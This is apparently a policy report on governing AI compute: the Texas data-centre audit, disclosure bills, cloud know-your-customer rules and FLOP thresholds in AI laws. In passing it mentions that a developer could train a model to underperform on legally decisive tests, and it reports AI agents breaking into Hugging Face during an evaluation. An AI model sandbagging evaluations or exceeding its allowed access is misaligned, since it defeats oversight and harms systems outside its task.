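Many developers request grid connections for sites they may never build, so the requests are poor evidence of what companies will build. The law firm Pillsbury reports that by August 2026 ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had requests for about 474 GW, roughly 90% of it for data centres. That is more than five times the highest demand Texas has recorded, and about fourteen times what all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would draw.

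### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the commission to audit every data centre in the connection process before any of them moved forward. Projects that failed to comply would be "denied connection to the Texas grid", according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). ERCOT stopped classifying Batch Zero projects and said it would not let large computing sites, including cryptocurrency mines, switch on until it had verified them, according to Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update*.

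The order had wide exemptions. Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026) lists three: projects under construction that already had approval to connect, sites that generate their own power and need no connection, and the parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid. In September Abbott narrowed the exemption for self-powered sites by asking the state's environmental regulator not to approve any data centre until the audit was complete.

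The strict version of the pause on grid approvals lasted less than three weeks. On 20 August the commission let ERCOT continue processing projects while it audited them. ERCOT checked whether 250 to 300 projects of 75 MW or more, with a combined demand of about 200 GW, were as far advanced as their developers claimed. It also sent a survey of more than 250 questions to computing sites of 25 MW or more that were not yet running. The survey covered electricity, water, cooling, public subsidies, ownership and effects on neighbours.

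In November the environmental regulator resumed its reviews, saying ERCOT had told it the audit was complete. One of the first permits went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. But on 3 December ERCOT still expected to need another week to finish, and it planned to present its findings on 17 December. The pause may return in a stricter form, because Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November, has promised a moratorium.

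The audit shows how much a state can learn when it controls something that developers need. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95% of the projects answered. ERCOT then asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their individual answers, but only six projects were willing. Developers worried about revealing exact locations, so ERCOT offered to publish only the county. It will not name those who refuse. The public will see mostly totals, although the state now has a detailed list of planned sites.

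### Disclosure in Washington and Brussels

A federal bill would make much of this information public. The *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, proposed by Senator Mark Warner in July 2026, would require yearly reports from any data centre with a power demand of 25 MW or more, whether or not it runs AI. Operators would report each site's electricity and water use for each month, peak demand, on-site generation and backup power. Operators of new sites would send estimates 180 days before opening. The Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency would publish the reports.

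The bill would also let officials ask the utility directly for the same information and would void any confidentiality agreement that stood in the way, which would help them check what a developer says. The penalties are small compared with the investment. An operator that knowingly filed nothing would owe up to $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year, while a site like Colossus 2 costs about $36 billion at the $38 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI uses to estimate costs.

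The reports would not name chips, customers or training runs, and a four-day run would not be visible in a monthly total. Another part of the same bill shows how hard it is to define a site by its use. It would deny a tax break to an "AI data center" unless the building has a high environmental rating. The bill defines the term as a data centre with at least one graphics processor and at least 20% of its use in AI. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) notes that the bill does not say how to calculate the 20%.

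Senator Mark Warner addresses data-centre disclosure and AI risk in separate bills. His office's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) lists data-centre disclosure under infrastructure and the testing of frontier models under national security. The testing bill would give the National Security Agency access to a model 21 days before release, and would select models by capability rather than by compute or electricity. King & Spalding consider both bills unlikely to pass in their current form before this Congress ends.

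The European Union already has a reporting duty, with a much lower threshold. Under its Energy Efficiency Directive, operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power report each year to a European database. They give the site's name, location, owner or operator and type, according to the law firm CMS's *Specification of the European publication obligations for data centres*. They also report on energy, computing equipment and data traffic, with a yearly deadline of 15 May, according to the industry association EUDCA's *Energy Efficiency Directive*. The European Commission's draft *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026) would grade sites from A to G by the ratio of the whole facility's energy use to that of its computing equipment. A ratio of 1.15 or less would earn an A, regardless of what the computers are used for.

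None of these energy rules aims at AI risk. Their thresholds still determine which sites an authority would know about, so it is worth converting them into H100s at the rates used earlier:

| Rule | Applies from | H100s at that size | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Batch Zero check | 75 MW | 52,000 | 57 days | Reliable grid |
| Texas survey | 25 MW | 17,000 | 170 days | Effects on communities |
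| Warner's disclosure bill | 25 MW | 17,000 | 170 days | Costs, energy and water |
| EU reporting | 500 kW of IT power | 390 | 20 years | Energy and water efficiency |

A single H100 site that completes the run in 100 days would fall under Warner's bill and the EU duty, but not the 75 MW check.

### Training across several sites

A developer can also split one training run across several buildings. Suppose it trains the 500-billion-parameter model from the first section at two sites. Each site holds a full copy of the model, processes half of every batch of text and calculates adjustments to the weights. The sites then exchange these adjustments and average them. At two bytes per parameter, each site sends the other 1 terabyte, which takes 8 seconds over a 1-terabit-per-second link.

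When a training run is split between sites, the delay depends on how often the sites exchange results. With 60 million tokens in a batch, a run on 33 trillion tokens has 550,000 steps, each lasting about 16 seconds if the run takes 100 days. Waiting 8 seconds for an exchange after every step would make the run 50% longer. A link ten times as fast would reduce the delay to about 5%, and the sites can hide part of it by sending data while they compute. They can also exchange results less often. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) had eight groups of chips train separately for hundreds of steps between exchanges. On small models, this worked as well as exchanging results after every step, with 500 times less communication.

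Leading developers already split training runs across data centres. *Gemini* (Gemini Team, 2023) reports that Google trained Gemini Ultra in several of its data centres, and Epoch AI has estimated that the run used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI said at the launch of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 that it had pre-trained the model in several data centres at once. Neither company published how much the split reduced training efficiency.

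A much smaller run over the ordinary internet is better documented. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes training a model of 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, with machines on three continents. The chips spent 83–96% of the time computing rather than waiting. The run used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10^26, so it is weak evidence about frontier training spread across many sites. The Google and OpenAI runs are better evidence against a rule based on site size, because such a rule is meant to cover companies with their own fast links.

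A developer could split the run of 10^26 FLOP between two 21 MW sites and keep both below Warner's 25 MW threshold. Executive Order 14110's duty to report large clusters had the same gap because it counted only machines in a single data centre, although the order's separate duty to report training runs would still have applied. The EU's threshold is much harder to avoid because the developer would need more than seventy sites. However, a lower threshold also covers thousands of ordinary data centres, and someone still has to work out which of them are working together. Epoch AI treats buildings less than about 10 km apart as one site if they share an owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. To find a split run, an authority would need to add up all the sites that one developer uses, including those it rents, but energy reports usually name the owner or operator instead of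 the customer.

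## Cloud providers and the identity of their customers

Energy reports don't show who the customer is, but a company that rents out chips has to know who is paying for them. Since it also counts the chips each customer uses, it can identify the few customers that could be training a frontier model.

Governments already require airlines to check who their passengers are and turn some of them away, and banks to keep records on their customers and stop illicit payments. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that compute providers should play a similar role for AI. One provider usually serves several AI developers, and far fewer companies can host frontier training than can run a bank, so a regulator would have few firms to supervise.

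### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues give providers four roles: securing AI models, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing the rules.

A cloud provider protects a model by securing its buildings, machines and network, and it can monitor its own systems for intruders. But someone who uses a stolen password to copy the model's weights may look like an ordinary user. Heim and colleagues stress that the provider's protection can fail if the developer neglects its own security.

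Record keeping takes little extra work, because providers need most of the data to run their business. They know who pays, which chips the customer uses and for how many hours. Ansari adds power draw, network bandwidth and the way the chips are connected to this list. From the chip-hours, a provider can calculate a ceiling on training compute. The run of 10^26 FLOP worked out earlier takes about 70 million H100-hours. A customer billed for that many hours performed at most 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, and reached that total only if the chips were never idle. The bill does not show what the computing was for, but after an incident investigators could use it to trace the activity to a real person or company.

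Verification means checking a customer's claims. A provider can compare identity documents with company registers, and it can often tell large-scale training from inference by the load on the chips and the network. Without access to the customer's code and data, it can't tell what text a model is learning from or whether the developer ran a required safety test. "Confidential computing" keeps a customer's data hidden from the provider even while the chips process it. Heim and colleagues hope it will let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else, but this still needs research.

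A provider can enforce a rule by refusing a customer or cutting off its access to chips. Cutting off access stops a training run but doesn't affect weights the customer has already copied elsewhere. If the customer also runs a public service on those chips, its users lose the service too. A provider that acts on usage data alone therefore risks causing a lot of damage because of a mistaken suspicion.

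### A know-your-customer rule, step by step

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for American cloud companies. It rested on two executive orders. Executive Order 13984, from January 2021, was a response to foreign hackers who rent American servers. Executive Order 14110 added reports on AI training. The rule would have worked as follows:

1. The trigger is a foreign customer who wants an account with an American provider or with a foreign company that resells its services.
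2. The provider checks the customer's identity, including the name, address and source of payment.
3. It keeps a record of these details and of the internet addresses from which the customer connects.
4. It reports to the Commerce Department if a foreign customer trains a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.
5. It refuses or restricts accounts if the department orders it to do so for a particular person or country.

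The department appears never to have finalised the rule. The revocation of Executive Order 14110 removed the basis for the AI reports, but not for the identity checks under the older order. Ansari writes that Executive Order 14110 "imposed" identity checks and treats them as a working precedent, but the order only required the department to propose them. The proposal therefore doesn't show how well providers would carry out such checks.

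The proposal also left out American customers, who include most of the leading developers. Heim and colleagues recommend extending the checks and records to domestic customers who use compute at frontier scale.

### The rule in force since November 2026

BIS introduced a different know-your-customer duty on 19 November 2026, as part of its export controls. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives companies from China and other restricted countries access to more than 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H100s. At the rates used earlier, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP and just over a year to complete one of 10^25. The rule therefore covers customers far smaller than a frontier developer.

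The supplier has to find out who directly or indirectly owns the data centre's customers. BIS expects the supplier to keep records of the data centre's own checks, according to the National Law Review. If the data centre withholds this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, as Katten explains. A data centre that refuses to identify its customers may therefore find it hard to buy more chips. There is no routine report on each customer, but a data centre needs a licence to serve a restricted company above the threshold.

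The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence. Data centres already serving such companies have 90 days, or until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, if someone files a notice with BIS.

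BIS may not have the legal power to do all this. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity fell outside export law, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. BIS also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently believing it needed one. The rule applies to exports and transfers abroad, so it does not clearly cover a Chinese company that rents chips located in Virginia.

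### The Remote Access Security Act

The *Remote Access Security Act*, the bill that BIS supported, would cover both gaps. The version the House passed on 12 January 2026 defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a location other than the item's. It would regulate such access under export law, like the shipment of goods, even when the chips are in the United States.

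The five steps differ under this bill, which mostly gives the Commerce Department power to write rules. The trigger is the secretary of commerce finding that the use of an item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill sets no chip threshold and requires no identity checks or regular reports. The department could require a licence, and if it refused one, the provider would have to turn the customer away. Penalties would apply to both the user and whoever provides prohibited access. The definition includes negligent access, although the bill does not lower the standard of intent for criminal cases. A provider that never asked who its customer was could therefore face penalties, which gives it a strong reason to check and keep records.

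The House passed HR 2683 by 369 votes to 22, and the bill authorises no new funding, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026). BIS would have to supervise a new kind of transaction with its existing budget. The bill had not passed the Senate by mid-November and is not one of the three chip bills meant for the defence act.

A weaker bill, the Cloud Security Act of June 2026, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to the news agency IANS in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). A voluntary scheme depends most on providers that have little reason to take part, because reporting a large customer may mean losing it.

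### What anti-money-laundering rules suggest

Supporters of these checks often point to banking, where the same five steps have been routine for decades. But the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze only about 0.2% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. Ronald Pol, a researcher on financial crime, estimated in 2020 that compliance costs more than a hundred times what governments recover from criminals. Seizures understate the benefit, because the rules also deter some crime and leave records for the police.

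Compute rules could be more cost-effective than banking rules if they apply only to very large customers. A bank has to look for criminals among millions of ordinary payments, whereas few companies rent 29,000 H100s for 100 days. The advantage shrinks as the threshold falls, because many more companies can rent 750 chips. Shell companies are as much of a problem for cloud providers as for banks.

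### Three hard cases

Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim under which each provider would add up a customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold. A customer could avoid these warnings by dividing its work among several providers. If it split the 70 million H100-hours equally among four, each would count 17.5 million, too few to trigger a warning set at half the threshold. Banks face the same problem when customers split up cash deposits. To detect the splitting, an authority would have to combine the providers' counts and know which accounts belong to the same customer.

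BIS's rule addresses part of this problem by counting "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Four sites working on one training run could meet this definition, although each operator might see only its own part. But a Chinese company that rents 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers, for ten separate jobs, would have 7,000 chips and stay below the threshold at each one.

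BIS was concerned about foreign subsidiaries renting chips they could not buy. In October 2023 the agency barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not say whether renting counted. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), data centres then opened in countries near China to serve Chinese customers. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule already covered such arrangements. WilmerHale reports that BIS's interpretation applies, for example, where a restricted company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable.

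NVIDIA has adopted the same dividing line and will not sell to buyers that rent more than 50% of their GPUs to Chinese companies, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. That test is weak for large sites. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass it while renting 40,000 to a Chinese developer, enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in under 100 days, though the November threshold would catch this rental.

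Checking a customer's ultimate parent company works when a subsidiary is open about its ownership, but less well when an independent company in Singapore rents the chips and trains a model for a Chinese developer. The November rule covers that arrangement too, but the provider may know only the company that signed the contract. NDTV Profit reports that the US government has accused Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, of using NVIDIA chips through data centres in East Asia. If Moonshot did so, the data centres may have believed the arrangement was legal.

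A developer that owns its cluster, as Google and Meta do, has no outside provider to report it. Heim and colleagues would treat the owner as a provider, so that a company could not escape the rules by calling its computing internal, but the company would then be reporting on itself. Even when a developer rents, the provider may have a stake in its success. Heim and colleagues note Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. Know-your-customer rules are most useful for finding unknown customers, and the largest developers are already well known. For them, an authority has to rely on developers' own reports and on audits.

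### Privacy and trade secrets

Customers put confidential code and data on rented machines, and many would leave a provider that read this material for the government. Heim and colleagues argue that providers don't need to read it, because billing records and basic technical measurements can show roughly what kind of work a customer is doing and how much compute it has used. Privacy law such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation mainly protects individuals, and the customers in question are a small number of large companies. In many cases the provider could keep the records itself and hand them over only in response to a warrant or a violation. It would automatically report only large training runs.

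This reply is fairly strong on personal privacy but weaker on trade secrets. Monthly chip-hour totals can show when a developer began a large run and how much it is spending, which competitors would like to know. An authority could limit this disclosure by asking providers only whether a customer has crossed the threshold. Foreign governments may still object to American companies reporting on their firms, and Heim and colleagues warn that such rules could make it harder for US providers to sell abroad.

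Aggregate data is also much less useful for policing how people use a finished model. A total of chip-hours does not show whether someone asked the model for help with a cyberattack, so the provider or developer would have to look at individual queries. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that this directly affects users' privacy. They would also have to check huge numbers of small requests, many of them sent by software, instead of a few long jobs from identifiable companies.

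## Compute thresholds and whom they cover

An authority that knows who owns or rents the largest clusters knows who could train a frontier model. It then needs a rule for which of those developers have legal duties, and for which models. Most frontier AI laws so far have used a threshold measured in FLOP.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. It selects models to examine, and the examination shows how dangerous they are. Training compute alone would be a poor measure of danger. MegaSyn, a small drug-design program, found tens of thousands of toxic candidate molecules in under six hours when researchers reversed its goal, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI. Many models trained with far more compute could not do this.

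A compute threshold that covers a harmless model creates some unnecessary work for the developer, but if the threshold misses a dangerous model, perhaps nobody outside the company will examine it.

### The lines in law

| Rule | Training compute | Further condition | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP | None, but the provider can contest the result | In force |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for most duties | In force |
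| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 | Large developers, on California's pattern | Enacted in 2026 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 | Most advanced technology, with wide effects on life, safety or basic rights | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Over 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
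| California SB 1047 | Over 10^26 | Training cost over $100 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |

In the EU, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP or after the provider learns that it will. The two weeks can therefore start before training does. The AI Act presumes that a model above this threshold poses "systemic risk", and the provider must test it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model, exceptionally, poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

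California's SB 53 includes neither remedy. According to the National Law Review, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", which, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The law therefore does not cover a company with $10 billion in revenue whose largest run took 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and it places only the lighter duties on a company with $400 million in revenue and a run of 10^27 FLOP.

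An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Legislators removed that power and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026) notes that New York and Illinois both drew on California's SB 53. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was broader than SB 53 and also covered models distilled from a frontier model, meaning trained on the larger model's outputs, if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. Later amendments brought the New York law close to California's.

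CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that the American thresholds are ten times higher than the EU's because they follow Executive Order 14110. No known model had used 10^26 FLOP when the Biden administration issued the order, so officials were aiming at future models. The EU's threshold covered the largest models that already existed, such as GPT-4. The order also set a much lower threshold for biological models to cover small, specialised systems, but an authority would struggle to verify how much of a model's training data was biological.

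South Korea's extra conditions should reduce the number of harmless models its law covers. They also give developers more to dispute, because "most advanced" has no numerical threshold.

### What counts as training

Most laws count more than the pre-training that the rule of thumb covers, but they don't all count the same things.

The EU's count is the broadest. It includes every activity meant to improve the model before deployment, and the Act's preamble lists pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is text generated by a model for use in training. At two operations per active parameter for each token, a model with 500 billion active parameters uses 10^25 FLOP to generate 10 trillion tokens, which alone equals the EU threshold.

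California counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as well as pre-training, toward its compute threshold (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but the statute does not mention synthetic data. Executive Order 14110 set the threshold number of operations and left the rules for counting them to later regulation.

Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training, 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^25 to write synthetic text. If the synthetic text does not count, the total is 9 × 10^25, which is below California's threshold of 10^26. The EU's method includes the synthetic text and gives 1.1 × 10^26. Two developers could therefore train identical models and honestly report totals on opposite sides of a threshold.

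DeepSeek's largest model is close to the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The rule of thumb puts its pre-training at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so it would cross the threshold if post-training and synthetic data generation added just over 3% more compute. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines allow a developer's estimate to be off by up to 30%, about ten times that gap.

The same guidelines cover companies that modify another company's model. A modifier takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For an original trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the modifier would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP. If it cannot find out how much compute the original used, it applies a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

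Few modifiers will use that much compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that methods applied after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would, at a small fraction of the cost. A company could therefore make a model much more capable without falling under the one-third rule.

SB 1047, the Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, instead set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at or above which fine-tuning a covered model would have produced a new covered model. SB 53 adds the compute a developer uses for fine-tuning to that of the original training run. On a literal reading, someone who slightly fine-tunes an open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP might become a frontier developer, though only a company with large revenue would face the heavier duties.

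### The case for a line in FLOP

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) make the best-known case for using training compute as a first filter. They advise basing the precautions a model needs on tests of the model itself, not on its training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* takes the same position, but it is not independent support because Heim co-wrote it.

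The main argument for compute thresholds is that they can be applied before training starts. To plan a large run, a developer has to choose the model's size and the amount of data and reserve the chips, so it can calculate the total compute in advance. It can then secure the site before there are any weights to steal. Capability tests can begin only once there is a model, by which time the developer has spent most of the money.

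Training compute is also easy to measure. The developer already has the figures, and a cloud provider's bill gives an upper limit. It is harder to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Evaluators need specialists, extensive access to the model and sometimes secret information. They also have to choose benchmarks and prompts, so two competent teams can reach different results. A developer could also train its model to do badly on the tests that determine whether the law applies.

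A developer can try to stay under a compute threshold by choosing a counting method that gives a lower total or by training with less compute. Supporters of thresholds reply that training with less compute normally produces a weaker model, so the most ambitious developers would not get the powerful models they want. The strength of this argument depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

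The threshold also spares small organisations. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, a run of 10^26 FLOP, which takes 70 million H100-hours, costs about $140 million, and a run of 10^25 costs about $14 million. Hardly any university could pay for the larger run. This protection weakens as computing gets cheaper, so SB 1047 preserved it by covering only models that also cost more than $100 million to train.

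After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned a group of academics to advise on a replacement. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) judged compute the most attractive of the cost-based thresholds, but recommended combining it with other measures for most purposes.

### Where compute and risk come apart

Sara Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, doubts that training compute predicts risk well enough even for a filter. She considers the relationship uncertain and too quick to change for a fixed threshold. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters, which Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed the next year with 8 billion. By the rule of thumb, training Falcon took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and training Llama took 7.2 × 10^23, less than a fifth as much, even though Meta used over four times as much text.

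Hooker compares models from different years. Compute should be a better guide among models trained at the same time with similar methods, but there are still exceptions. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5, its very large model of February 2025, worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. This is an outsider's belief about OpenAI's judgement, so it carries limited weight.

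Capabilities can also appear abruptly. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance jumped once training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. Even if they are right, regulators have the same practical problem, because a useful threshold would have to be just below a jump that nobody has located.

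Hooker would prefer thresholds that are updated as the field changes, together with an index of several risk indicators. Newsom raised a similar objection when he vetoed SB 1047, arguing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models may miss smaller ones that are just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The two decisions are easier to reconcile if the threshold only serves to select which developers are covered, since SB 53 mostly requires them to disclose information and SB 1047 would have required much more.

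Training thresholds don't count compute used after training, as Toby Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. A developer can use such compute to improve a model's answers by letting it work longer on each question, or by having it try many times and choosing the best attempt. Ord argues that if developers put most of their additional compute into inference for users, this could derail governance based on training thresholds.

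The compute involved is small compared with that of a training run. By the earlier figures for a model with 100 billion parameters, processing 10 million tokens on a single task takes 2 × 10^18 FLOP. Ten thousand copies doing this use 2 × 10^22 FLOP, one five-thousandth of 10^26. The operator could get much better results on a hard problem without changing the model's size for legal purposes.

Ord separates this from inference during training, such as the attempts a model generates in reinforcement learning. A broad rule such as the EU's includes the compute for these attempts in the total. Whether the shift towards inference makes a threshold ineffective therefore depends partly on whether the inference happens during training and partly on what compute the rule counts.

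### How quickly a line goes out of date

If better algorithms and data cut the compute that a given capability requires by a factor of *g* each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is:

years = ln 10 ÷ ln *g*

If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 a year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP will need less than 10^25 after about 2.1 years. At a factor of 6 a year, this takes about 1.3 years. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that better algorithms are equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, or a factor of 2.5 a year, which would make the period about two and a half years. Laws often go unamended for longer than any of these periods.

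Developers keep using more compute for their largest training runs. Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models, while models trained with less compute gain the capabilities that led legislators to choose it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103–306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45–148 above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028.

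Some authorities can update their thresholds faster than others. The European Commission can change its threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition, which the legislature must then pass.

Some researchers would build the adjustment into the unit. "Effective compute" expresses a training run in terms of a base year's efficiency, much as economists correct prices for inflation. If efficiency improves threefold a year, 10^26 FLOP at 2023 efficiency corresponds to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP in 2026. But researchers have not agreed on how to measure efficiency, and the result depends on the task they use. Developers could therefore dispute the measurement, and the threshold would lose much of its simplicity.

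### Claude models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and co-author of the scaling-law paper described earlier, said that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP. He gave no figures for individual models and did not explain how he counted compute. The method matters because, as the example above shows, a developer who left out reinforcement learning or synthetic data could report a total below 10^26 FLOP for a model that would exceed it under a broader count.

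In 2025 Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger. Simon Willison reproduced the note on his weblog. The claim about Claude 3.7 Sonnet is plausible, because $30 million pays for about 2 × 10^25 FLOP at $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation.

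CSIS describes the restricted release in April 2026 of Claude Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. An outside estimate in *My picture of the present in AI*, on the forum LessWrong, puts its training compute at about 10^27 FLOP, assuming chips drawing 300 MW, 8-bit arithmetic, 40% utilisation and a three-month run. These assumptions are guesses based on the power AI companies had in late 2025, so the true figure could easily be several times smaller or larger.

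McCandlish said "most", so both accounts can be correct. If they are, the threshold still covered the model that most alarmed officials. But it may not cover equally capable models indefinitely. At the rates worked out above, a capability that took 10^27 FLOP in April 2026 would need less than 10^26 by some time between the summer of 2027 and the autumn of 2028.

California's SB 53 requires a transparency report for each new frontier model, so if McCandlish is right, that requirement did not apply to most of Anthropic's releases in 2026. The company itself remains covered by the law as long as it has trained one model above the threshold. The EU's threshold would cover any of these models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, but outsiders cannot tell how many there are without compute figures for each model.

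Anthropic has enough chips for larger runs. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Spent entirely on H100s at $2 an hour, that sum would have paid for about seventy runs of 10^26 FLOP. The size of a single run is therefore a poor measure of a company's resources, which is one reason to consider other triggers.

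### Other ways to choose whom to cover

Two hypothetical developers have models that give the same dangerous help with cyberattacks. The rich one has $10 billion in revenue, spends $5 billion a year on research and trained its model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The small one has $20 million in revenue, spends $50 million on research and needed only 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Trigger | Rich, efficient firm | Small, efficient firm |
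|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Missed | Missed |
| 10^25 FLOP | Covered | Missed, unless an authority can designate it |
| 10^24 FLOP | Covered | Covered, with many harmless models |
| Dangerous capability | Covered after a test | Covered if somebody tests it |
| $1 billion a year in research spending | Covered | Missed |

**Lowering the threshold** is the simplest change. Moving California's threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would cover the rich firm. Covering the small firm would require a threshold of about 10^24 FLOP, and a training run of that size costs $1.4 million at the rental price used above. Many universities and start-ups could then fall under the law. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year, legislators would also have to lower the threshold again after two years to cover the same capability.

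Kumar and Manning examine a threshold that moves with the largest training run to date, such as one covering every model within a factor of ten of it. They expect this to cover a fairly steady 14–16 new models a year, so the regulator's workload would stay manageable. But a moving threshold doesn't adjust for efficiency. If the largest run took 1.3 × 10^26 × 10 = 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, as calculated for Mythos, the threshold would be 1.3 × 10^26, and the rich firm's model would fall even further below it than it falls below today's threshold.

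**Capability triggers** address the danger directly and could cover both firms. But an authority can't run expensive tests on every new model, so it needs a way to choose which ones to test, and a compute threshold is the obvious one. The small firm may not know that its model is dangerous. The EU combines the two approaches by using compute for routine cases and designation for exceptions, which works only if the Commission learns of the exceptions.

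**Triggers based on the firm** depend on the developer's size. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) proposes regulating the large companies at the frontier and suggests yearly spending on AI research and development as a possible test. This test avoids arguments over what counts as part of a training run. It also suits risks that arise inside the company, such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents during an evaluation.

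In 2025 Anthropic suggested covering developers with annual revenue of about $100 million, or research or capital spending of about $1 billion, and its June 2026 policy framework again uses thresholds based on the firm. McCandlish's statement supports the kind of rule his company already prefers, but it is not simply a plea for exemption, because such a rule would cover Anthropic whatever its models' FLOP totals.

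Thresholds based on revenue and on research spending cover different firms. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. A revenue threshold would not cover such a company, but a research spending threshold would once it spent the money. A revenue threshold alone would also cover supermarkets and oil companies. Companies could try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing their spending among subsidiaries, so the law has to combine the spending of affiliates, as SB 53 does with revenue.

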